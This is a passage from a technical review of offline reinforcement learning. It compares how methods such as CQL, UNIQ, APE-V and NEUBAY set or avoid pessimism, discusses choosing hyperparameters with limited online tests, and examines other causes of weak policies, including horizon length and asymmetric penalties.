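The method still scored well, averaging 84.5 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 78.8 for MCQ and 66.7 for CQL. It had the highest score on 12 of them. It lost to MCQ on halfcheetah-random (19.6 against 28.5) and walker2d-random (11.3 against 17.0). A strong penalty usually lowers scores most on random data, so these are poor results for a method designed to avoid excessive pessimism. Its largest gains over the other methods were on medium-expert and expert data.

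The filter for likely actions accounts for part of the improvement. Adding it alone raised the average for MCQ from 78.8 to 83.0, for CQL from 66.7 to 75.9, and for PBRL from 75.0 to 79.2. PBRL, an earlier ensemble method that penalises recorded and proposed actions separately, is the most similar to the new method, so the changing weights and other differences may contribute about 5 points. In a separate test on walker2d-medium, the changing weights helped more than the filter did. However, that test compared them with weights fixed at 0.1 and 1, not with the best fixed weights.

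Wang and colleagues also checked for pessimism directly. They trained soft actor-critic online in Hopper, treated its Q-values on 100 test samples as the true values, and found that their critic's estimates were closer to these than PBRL's or MCQ's. But those Q-values are for the policy that soft actor-critic learned online, and an accurate critic should give lower values for a weaker policy. Lower estimates could therefore reflect either excessive pessimism or a correct evaluation of a worse policy.

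### A different expectile for each state

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, adapts the level of caution by state, which a single penalty weight cannot do. UNIQ builds on IQL, where a low expectile $\eta$ means low expectations of the agent's later decisions. It trains a small ensemble of value networks and lets $\eta$ depend on how much they disagree:

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{1+e^{\,5(u(s)-1)}}, \qquad u(s) = \frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q}$$

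Here $\sigma(s)$ is the standard deviation across the ensemble and $\hat q$ is a scale that makes it comparable between tasks. With $\eta_{\min} = 0.5$ and $\eta_{\max} = 0.9$, the expectile is about 0.90 where the networks agree, 0.7 at $u = 1$ and 0.50 at $u = 2$.

The scale comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into an error limit without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. UNIQ sets aside 20% of the transitions and measures how far each one departs from the Bellman equation:

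$$\left|\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right|$$

It then sets $\hat q$ to the 90th percentile of these errors. If a new transition comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least 90%.

That guarantee does not apply to the level of pessimism. It covers Bellman errors, but UNIQ divides a different quantity, the ensemble's disagreement, by $\hat q$. It also holds on average over the data, not for each state, and a new policy may visit states that are rare in the data. Upadhyay acknowledges that $\hat q$ acts as a common scale factor and gives no per-state guarantee.

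UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine locomotion datasets, against 81.6 for IQL, 89.7 for ReBRAC and 92.9 for EDAC. It beat IQL on all nine, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. Upadhyay took the other methods' scores from published reports and presents UNIQ as an alternative to the stronger methods that needs fewer computing resources, with about a tenth of EDAC's estimated memory use.

The ablation tests give little support to the idea that adapting the expectile produced these gains. They use one random seed on four datasets, where full UNIQ averages 59.4 and a version with only one network averages 59.1. With one network there is no disagreement to measure, so the expectile stays at its maximum and no uncertainty penalty applies.

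The test runs also don't match the main results. On hopper-medium-replay, full UNIQ scores 59.3 with the first seed, but the main table reports an average of 101.6 over three seeds, including that one. The other two seeds would have to average about 123, far above any other score in the comparison, so the two sets of runs must differ in some way the paper does not explain.

UNIQ also has a fixed penalty weight. The critic's target subtracts $\kappa$ standard deviations from the next state's value, and Upadhyay sets $\kappa$ to 0 for two datasets and 0.5 for the other seven. On hopper-medium-replay, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 58.1 to 13.7. Upadhyay argues that assigning $\kappa$ by task beats any single value, but three of the four scores reported for full UNIQ match those for $\kappa = 1$. Replacing those three with the scores listed for $\kappa = 0.5$ would give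 an average of about 57.5, slightly below the 57.7 for $\kappa = 0$ on every dataset.

### Settings that the adaptive methods leave open

The best level of pessimism can differ widely even between datasets from the same robot. Kim and Oh settled on an $\alpha$ of 0.1 for hopper-medium and 10 for hopper-expert. A method that adapts would be most useful if it removed this choice, but the methods with published details mostly move it elsewhere:

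| Method | What adapts | What the user still sets | How the paper treats that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | nothing in the version they ran | $\alpha$, $\delta$ and the number of data clusters | compares returns at five values of $\delta$ |
| Kim and Oh | nothing on most tasks | $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ | searches 56 combinations and reports the best for each dataset |
| Wang and colleagues | $\beta$ and $\omega$ | their starting values and $N$ | compares returns on one dataset |
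| Upadhyay | the expectile in each state | $\kappa$ and $\eta_{\max}$ | assigns one of two configurations to each dataset |

The returns in these comparisons come from running the policies in the simulator. Upadhyay is the exception, claiming to choose $\kappa$ without any interaction by using "held-out validation returns" on the calibration data. The paper doesn't explain how this works, given that held-out transitions contain the returns of the old policy but not those of a new one.

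### Choosing a level from the dataset alone

Picking the agent with the highest predicted value, the most obvious substitute for test runs, always selects the weakest penalty, whether or not it works best. CQL's policy maximises its return in the empirical environment minus $\alpha$ times a divergence. For any fixed policy, that penalised value falls or stays the same as $\alpha$ rises, so its maximum does too. The weakest penalty happens to be right in the two-action problem, where the critic's values are correct, but it is the worst choice in the hallway, where the critic overrates the action that hits a wall. Wu and colleagues' finding that Q-values were a poor guide when choosing settings for BRAC is consistent with this.

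Predictions are more useful for following a single training run. In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) adapt the way practitioners diagnose supervised learning. They track the average Q-value of recorded actions and the training losses of a conservative method such as CQL:

- If the average Q-value rises and then falls as training continues, they treat the agent as overfitted. They keep a policy from near the peak and restrict the network, for example with dropout.
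- If the losses stay high, they treat it as underfitted and use a larger network.

Using these rules without any online tuning, they obtained effective policies in simulation and for three tasks on two real robots. The tasks required manipulating objects from camera images, with a reward only for success.

The workflow compares stages of a single run with a fixed penalty, so it doesn't determine which $\alpha$ to use. Changing the penalty itself shifts the average Q-value, so average Q-values aren't directly comparable between runs with different penalties. A Q-value curve that falls late in training can also look like over-conservatism, but Kumar and colleagues recommend stopping earlier or using a more restricted network, not weakening the penalty.

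*Off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's return from the recorded data, is limited by the same lack of records for new actions. Its estimates are most reliable for policies close to the data, so they are least helpful for deciding whether to let the agent move further away.

### Counting the test runs

If some testing is unavoidable, a fair comparison should state how much each method had. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) make this argument in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, where they call the number of policies a practitioner can test the *online evaluation budget*. This budget depends on the problem, since a failed policy does far more harm in a power grid than in a simulator.

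They propose to report the expected best score for each budget. Suppose a search over settings has produced $n$ policies with scores $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_n$. If someone draws $k$ of them at random, with repeats possible, and keeps the best, the expected score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that the best of the $k$ draws is policy $i$. This needs no training beyond the search itself.

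EDAC's scores at five diversification weights on two Hopper datasets, from the experiments of An and colleagues, show how much the budget can matter:

| Policies tested | hopper-medium | hopper-random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 93.5 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 98.6 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 101.2 | 19.8 |
| Best of the five weights | 102.2 | 25.3 |

Choosing one weight at random scores 26 points lower than the best weight on hopper-medium and almost two thirds lower on hopper-random. The calculation treats each score as exact, but the score from one test episode is noisy, so identifying the best of several policies takes more runs than the table suggests.

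Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that the ranking of algorithms in robotics, finance and energy management depended on how many policies could be evaluated online. When that number was small, behavioural cloning was often preferable to offline reinforcement learning. An algorithm with a high best score can do worse than behavioural cloning if its performance is sensitive to the penalty weight and the user can try only one policy.

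*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work for extensive, undocumented tuning in the environment. Its evaluation protocol treats the choice between trained policies as a bandit problem, in which each policy is an arm and each test episode is a pull. The user can then stop testing policies that do badly, and the protocol reports performance as the number of episodes grows. Jackson and colleagues also combined many earlier methods in one shared set of hyperparameters, called Unifloral, and used it to develop two algorithms, TD3-AWR and MoBRAC, that substantially outperformed established ones under this protocol.

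An adaptive method should be judged in the same way. Its extra complexity is justified if its default setting, or the best of two or three settings, beats a fixed penalty tuned with the same number of tests. Kim and Oh's curves over $\alpha$ on Walker2d come closest to such a comparison, since they show a range of settings instead of only the best one. But $\lambda$ still has to be chosen for each dataset, and the chosen values on Walker2d range from 0.5 to 0.99.

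## Training without a penalty, and other explanations for weak policies

The methods so far assume lower returns where data is missing. A Bayesian agent instead considers all the environments that fit the dataset, weights each by its probability, and looks for the policy with the highest average return. An agent trained this way may not need a penalty. Other researchers question whether the amount of pessimism is what makes offline policies weak.

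### Averaging over plausible environments

Many different environments can agree on everything in a dataset and differ elsewhere. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, start with a prior, which is a belief about how likely each environment is before seeing the data. Combining it with the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ gives a posterior $P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})$ over environments $\mathcal{M}$. The agent then maximises

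$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the policy's return in environment $\mathcal{M}$. A pessimistic agent would maximise something close to the lowest of these returns instead of their average.

Maximising the average is like acting in an environment drawn at random from the posterior without knowing which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here the agent sees the current state but not which environment it is in. What happens as it acts is evidence about the environment, but a policy that depends only on the current state can't use that evidence.

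One example is a driver choosing between well-recorded main roads and a rarely recorded side street. Suppose the side street takes 4 minutes if clear and 20 if blocked, with equal probability. The driver can see a blockage early and turn back, which makes the whole trip 12 minutes.

| Policy | Clear | Blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Side street, never turning back | 4 | 20 | 12 |
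| Side street, turning back if blocked | 4 | 12 | 8 |

A pessimistic agent takes the main road, the best fixed route, but the adaptive policy is 2 minutes faster on average. This advantage depends on $p$, the probability that the side street is clear. The adaptive policy takes $12 - 8p$ minutes on average, so it is faster than the main road only when $p$ is above 0.25. If the logbook has no entries for a road, $p$ comes from the prior alone.

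Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective is, in general, adaptive, and that in some problems even the best policy that doesn't depend on history does far worse.

Their algorithm, APE-V, trains several critics, each representing one plausible environment. A list of weights $b$ records how well each critic fits the current episode. The weights start out equal. After every step, the algorithm multiplies the weight of critic $k$ by

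$$\exp\left(-\Big|Q_k(s,b,a) - \big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_k(s',b,a')\right]\big)\Big|^2\right)$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A critic whose values don't match the observed reward and next state therefore loses weight. With two critics whose errors are 0 and 1, equal weights become 0.73 and 0.27 after one step. The policy takes $b$ as an extra input, and its training maximises the weighted average of the critics for many different values of $b$.

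Ghosh and colleagues tested this in a room with four doors, where a photograph shows which one is unlocked. A fixed policy that misreads the photograph tries the same locked door for the whole episode, while APE-V moves on to another. APE-V often succeeded even when only one critic had read the photograph correctly. An agent using a lower confidence bound did poorly in such cases, because the critics' disagreement led it to penalise the correct door.

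The gains were smaller in mazes that the agent saw as images. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, and a conservative version solved 75%. After training on 200 mazes, they solved 31% and 23%, respectively.

On the D4RL benchmark, APE-V scored higher than SAC-N on walker2d-medium (90.3 to 87.9) but lower on hopper-medium-replay (98.5 to 101.8). Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on D4RL relatively minor and suggest that its datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses open. In these experiments they trained APE-V's critics with SAC-N's pessimistic method, so the scores don't show how well an agent does without pessimism.

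### One hundred simulated worlds

Ni and colleagues train their agent, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), without any penalty. NEUBAY is the agent from their penalty sweep, and it represents the posterior with an ensemble of 100 simulators, also called world models.

In the bandit with an unrecorded second arm, the models' estimates for that arm are spread widely above and below the first arm's average. The agent therefore trains in some models where the second arm is better and others where it is worse, and so learns to start by testing the second arm. The spread comes largely from random differences between the networks rather than from knowledge about bandits, so it is a convenient prior but may not be realistic.

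For tasks with many steps, NEUBAY produces each simulated episode, or rollout, as follows:

1. It picks a recorded state from any point in an episode, together with everything that happened before it.
2. It picks one of the 100 models and keeps it for the whole rollout, because each model represents one possible world.
3. The agent acts in that model until the episode ends or the models' disagreement about a step exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the largest disagreement on any recorded state-action pair.

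The agent's memory can span an episode of 1,000 steps, so it can adapt to the world it is in.

MOPO's rollouts on D4RL last 1 or 5 steps, while NEUBAY's can last up to a full episode. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps.

Rollouts of this length usually fail because model errors compound. Ni and colleagues reduce the problem with layer normalisation in the world models, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the distance it moves over $H$ steps grows at most linearly with $H$. Without layer normalisation, predicted states for HalfCheetah diverged after around ten steps.

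### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Repeated Bellman backups along a rollout of $H$ steps give the first action the target

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H Q(\hat s_H,\hat a_H)$$

where the hats mark simulated quantities. The sum contains rewards predicted by the world model. The last term is the critic's estimate of everything after the rollout, which can be badly wrong, as the estimate for Mill Lane was. A longer rollout gives that estimate less weight.

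Suppose the critic's final estimate is 50 too high, each simulated reward is 0.1 too high, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The errors in the target are then:

| Rollout length | From the critic's estimate | From simulated rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 48.0 |
| 64 | 26.3 | 4.7 | 31.0 |
| 512 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 10.2 |

Long rollouts help only if the simulated rewards are accurate enough. If each reward were 0.5 too high, the total error would be 50 at every rollout length.

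Ni and colleagues tested this by lowering the disagreement threshold, which shortens the rollouts. The columns show the share of recorded state-action pairs whose disagreement is at or below the threshold:

| Benchmark | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
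| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

If simulated steps were as uncertain as recorded ones, and independent of each other, a rollout would last about 100 steps on average at the 99% threshold and 10 at the 90% threshold. At 90%, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and the critic's estimates were far above the returns the agent earned. This supports the explanation that short rollouts cause overestimation. The drop in scores would probably have been somewhat smaller if Ni and colleagues had not tuned the other settings for the 100% threshold.

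### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

The comparison covers 33 datasets. On each benchmark, NEUBAY's average is below that of the best conservative method that also learns a model:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

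The Adroit and AntMaze averages are lower here than in the threshold test because they include the datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

NEUBAY has the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains are statistically significant. On one pen-twirling dataset, it raised the best score from 74.1 to 91.3. On walker2d-medium, it scored 106.4 against a previous best of 95.5, though with a standard deviation of 23.0 over six seeds. Among D4RL's locomotion tasks, it fell furthest behind the best method on hopper-medium, scoring 54.2 against 110.8.

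Ni and colleagues also group the datasets by coverage and by the quality of the recorded behaviour. Their "medium quality" category includes data from experts who were not fully optimal.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The bandit example suggests that dropping the penalty should help most when the data are poor. NEUBAY does reasonably well on 10 of the 11 low-quality datasets, but it is more often among the best on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. The accuracy of the world models probably matters as much as the room for improvement over the recorded behaviour. On narrow data, the models have few examples of what happens when the agent acts differently.

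Ni and colleagues also tested how much NEUBAY gains from adapting as it acts. They replaced the agent with one without memory, which sees only the current state, and retuned its share of real data. The average fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL, so most of NEUBAY's performance on these robots does not depend on memory. That performance is evidence that long rollouts can replace a penalty, but not strong evidence for Ghosh and colleagues' case for adaptive policies. On the four AntMaze datasets, however, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without memory.

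Standard benchmarks may also understate the value of adapting. In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out that offline benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves as it acts. They propose summing the return over several episodes in the same environment, with the agent's memory carried over from one episode to the next. They also propose that some test environments differ from the one that produced the data.

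They argue that offline training should preserve a policy's ability to learn if it will be trained further. If a conservative method gives a good action almost no probability, that action may be hard to recover later. But they accept that moderate conservatism may still be necessary, and they describe the return of overestimation as a major challenge once the explicit penalty is relaxed.

### Caution without a penalty

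Stopping a rollout at an uncertain step looks like a form of caution. Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY free of "explicit conservatism", meaning that nothing deliberately makes its policy learning pessimistic, but they also count restricting rollouts among the conservative techniques of earlier methods.

Like NEUBAY, MOReL stops a simulated episode at an uncertain step, but it then gives the agent a negative reward, according to its paper. NEUBAY instead uses the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so an uncertain action can keep a high value. If pessimism means deliberately lowering values where data are thin, NEUBAY's cut-off isn't pessimistic. Stricter cut-offs led to higher value estimates, whereas a stricter penalty lowers them.

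The cut-off is still a form of caution about the world models, because it relies on the same kind of disagreement that other methods turn into a penalty. Ni and colleagues did not try thresholds above the largest disagreement in the data. NEUBAY's other safeguards include keeping the real data in training and using a very low learning rate for the memory network, which helps curb overestimation. If value estimates are still too high, Ni and colleagues advise lowering the discount factor.

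NEUBAY replaces the penalty with other controls, two of which still need tuning in the true environment. Ni and colleagues suggest tuning them with the learned world models instead. Until that works, choosing settings without test runs remains a problem even without the penalty.

### Good values, poor use of them

A policy can also be weak for reasons other than the strength of its penalty. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) separate three possible causes: the critic's values may be wrong, the policy may make poor use of them, or the policy may act badly in states missing from the data.

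They used methods that train the critic without involving the policy, so that different policies could learn from the same critic. They also varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately, in 15,488 runs across eight environments. They compared three ways of obtaining a policy:

- *Weighted cloning* is IQL's policy step.
- *Value gradient with imitation* combines Q-values with an imitation term, much like TD3+BC.
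- *Sampling* draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

These are some of the scores with IQL's critic, averaged over all amounts of data:

| Task | Weighted cloning | Value gradient with imitation | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large AntMaze, varying goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
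| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large AntMaze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |

Across all tasks and critics, the value gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. The gap was widest on exploratory data, which is varied but far from optimal.

Park and colleagues give several reasons why weighted cloning can produce weak policies. It can't move beyond the range of the recorded actions. If the recorded throttle settings are 0.2 and 0.4 but the critic's values keep rising up to 0.6, the cloned policy stays at or below 0.4. Weighted cloning may also learn from very few examples, since a record with weight $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$. And because all the weights are positive, a flexible network may memorise every recorded action when each state occurs only once.

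These results bear directly on the amount of pessimism, because weighted cloning and the value gradient with imitation both contain a behaviour constraint. Park and colleagues tuned its strength separately for each setting. On the Walker task with exploratory data, weighted cloning remained poor even when they loosened the constraint by putting a very large weight on the values ($\beta = 100$ in IQL's formula), so the constraint's form mattered more there than its strength.

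The strength of the imitation term still mattered within the value-gradient method, and an intermediate setting worked best in the large AntMaze with varying goals. With a strong term, the return depended mainly on the amount of data for the policy, so better value estimates brought little benefit, whereas with a weak term it depended mainly on the critic's data.

The study also doesn't test critics with CQL's penalty or an ensemble penalty, so those methods may still be too pessimistic. The policy isn't always the main problem, either. In the large AntMaze with one goal, all three policy methods scored 0 with a critic that estimated only the behaviour policy's values, and between 12 and 24 with IQL's critic. Learning good values matters more there because rewards are sparse and paths to the goal are long.

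### States that the data don't contain

Park and colleagues examined the remaining cause by comparing learned policies with near-optimal expert policies. They measured the average squared difference between the two policies' actions on training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and states the learned policy visits when it acts. They then fine-tuned IQL agents online on six D4RL tasks.

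In many of these tasks, only the error on the visited states fell during fine-tuning. This error was the best predictor of return. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn a policy that is about as good as it can be on familiar states, and that performance often depends on how well the policy generalises to new ones.

The second part of that conclusion has better support than the first. An error that stays flat on familiar states may still be large. The learned policy may also differ from the expert's in ways that don't affect the return.

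Broader data are one remedy. Park and colleagues collected data from experts with varying amounts of random noise, and more noise generally led to better policies, even though it made the recorded actions worse. The noise took the experts into more states, including some that a learned policy might later reach by mistake. This is a reason to prefer broad coverage to near-perfect demonstrations when practitioners can choose what to record.

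Another remedy adjusts the action as the agent acts, without further training of the critic:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of a step towards higher Q-values. This change, called OPEX, takes one line of code and improved on IQL in many of the eight tasks. A related method updates the policy itself on the states it visits and achieved similar gains.

Park and colleagues interpret these gains as evidence that generalisation was the problem. But OPEX adjusts the action in every state, familiar or new, and moves it away from a policy that IQL had kept close to the data. The gains could therefore also mean that IQL's behaviour constraint was too strong. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that applies the adjustment only in familiar states or only in new ones.

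### Long chains of decisions

A lack of data does not seem to be the only cause of weak policies. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested existing algorithms with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, on tasks that earlier methods had not solved, and many stopped improving well below the maximum score.

The proposed cause is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent has to plan. With one-step backups, information about a reward 1,000 steps away has to pass through about 1,000 value estimates, each of which can add an error. Treating ten steps as one reduces the number of estimates to about 100. Techniques that shorten the horizon substantially improved performance on large datasets, and SHARSA, a simple method designed to do this, scaled best of the methods evaluated.

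The levelling-off alone doesn't rule out pessimism as a cause, since CQL's penalty doesn't shrink when more data of the same kind are added. The improvement from shorter horizons is better evidence because it suggests a specific cause other than the penalty.

Horizon reduction is compatible with NEUBAY's need for long rollouts, because both methods make the agent rely less on a long chain of estimated values. Horizon reduction leaves fewer estimates between an action and its eventual reward, while NEUBAY replaces many of the estimates with simulated rewards.

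Horizon reduction has its own risk. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data. For example, two roads may look identical for the first five minutes, but one is closed further on. An agent that judges them only by five-minute segments, with no estimate of what follows, can't tell which to take. The paper presents this as a limit on when horizon reduction is safe, not as evidence against its gains.

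### The structure of the penalty

Even a small penalty can do harm if it falls unevenly on the actions. Suppose an agent values the main road at −10 and the side street at −4. Subtracting 100 from both leaves the side street ahead, because the gap between them stays the same. Subtracting only 7, but from the side street alone, lowers its value to −11 and puts the main road ahead.

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) extends this idea to situations the agent has not seen in training. Its main example is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle, and the hand must reach the circle's centre. The agent trains with four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested on all the others.

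Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so the problem has a *symmetry*. A value function respects the symmetry if it gives each action the same value in the original and rotated scenes. Pessimism can make these values differ if, for instance, the dataset contains an action often at one shoulder position and rarely at another.

To study the structure of pessimism separately from its source, Weltevrede and colleagues train a network to copy a given set of pessimistic Q-values, $\hat Q$, on states that the optimal policy visits during training. There is no bootstrapping. They measure the amount of pessimism by the largest difference between the true value and the pessimistic one:

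$$\eta_{\max} = \max_{s,a}\left[Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\right]$$

Their first theorem concerns pessimistic values that respect the symmetry across the training positions. Let $\delta_Q$ be the smallest gap between the highest value of an optimal action and the highest value of any other action. According to the theorem, if $\delta_Q$ is large enough, the network also chooses optimal actions in the test positions, with high probability. The required gap doesn't depend on the amount of pessimism.

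The proof has two main steps and assumes infinitely wide networks. First, the average of infinitely many such networks, trained on all four rotations, gives nearly the same values in a test position as in the matching training position. Call the largest difference $C_1$. Second, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, a single network is within $C_2(\epsilon)$ of that average. Each value in a test position is therefore off by at most $C_1 + C_2(\epsilon)$, and the best action stays ahead if

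$$\delta_Q > 2\big(C_1 + C_2(\epsilon)\big)$$

If the pessimistic values are −50 for the best action and −52 for the next, for example, errors below 1 can't reverse their order.

The published proof doesn't fully support the claim about unlimited pessimism. $C_1$ depends on the magnitude of the values that the network copies. Weltevrede and colleagues replace this magnitude with that of the true values, reasoning that pessimistic values are never higher. But a lower value can have a larger magnitude, as when the true value is 1 and the pessimistic value is −100. The gap $\delta_Q$ may therefore have to grow as pessimism increases.

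According to the second theorem, a mildly pessimistic value function can generalise worse than a far more pessimistic one. The proof uses a problem in which the values of the suboptimal actions follow a false pattern as the scene rotates. The optimal action has the highest value in every training position, but the network extends the pattern to the positions in between, where it gives a suboptimal action the highest value. The claim that the better function can be *arbitrarily* more pessimistic relies on the first theorem, so the gap in that theorem's proof affects it too.

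### The reacher experiment

Weltevrede and colleagues also tested the idea on the simulated arm with ordinary finite networks and 50 seeds. The maximum return is about 1.

| Pessimism $\eta_{\max}$ | Symmetric: training | Symmetric: test | Asymmetric: training | Asymmetric: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
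| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The agent scores 0.99 in new positions with symmetric pessimism of 10, about ten times the maximum return, but 0.73 with asymmetric pessimism of 0.1. So more pessimism can go with better generalisation, at least in this task and over this range.

The amount of pessimism also matters. With asymmetric values, more pessimism lowers the test return, and at a pessimism level of 10 the agent also fails in the positions it trained on. With symmetric values, more pessimism helps at first, probably because it widens the gap between the best action and the others. Real datasets rarely cover all situations evenly, so pessimism in agents trained on them will often be asymmetric, and reducing it may still help if the asymmetry can't be corrected.

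Weltevrede and colleagues then trained IQL on data from only one shoulder position. They supplied the missing symmetry through *data augmentation*, which here means rotating the recorded scenes by multiples of 90 degrees. One version simply adds the rotated scenes to the policy's training data. The other adds a *consistency loss*, which penalises the policy for responding differently to a scene and its rotated copy. The test returns over 20 seeds were:

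| Data | No augmentation | Rotated scenes added | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The consistency loss almost tripled the return on mixed data, although it wasn't designed to weaken IQL's pessimism. Results with CQL were similar. But part of the gain comes from the rotations, which give the agent information about the task that the dataset lacks. The method also requires someone to know the symmetry in advance, and a commuter's road network has no such symmetry. Weltevrede and colleagues tested the method only on this one arm.
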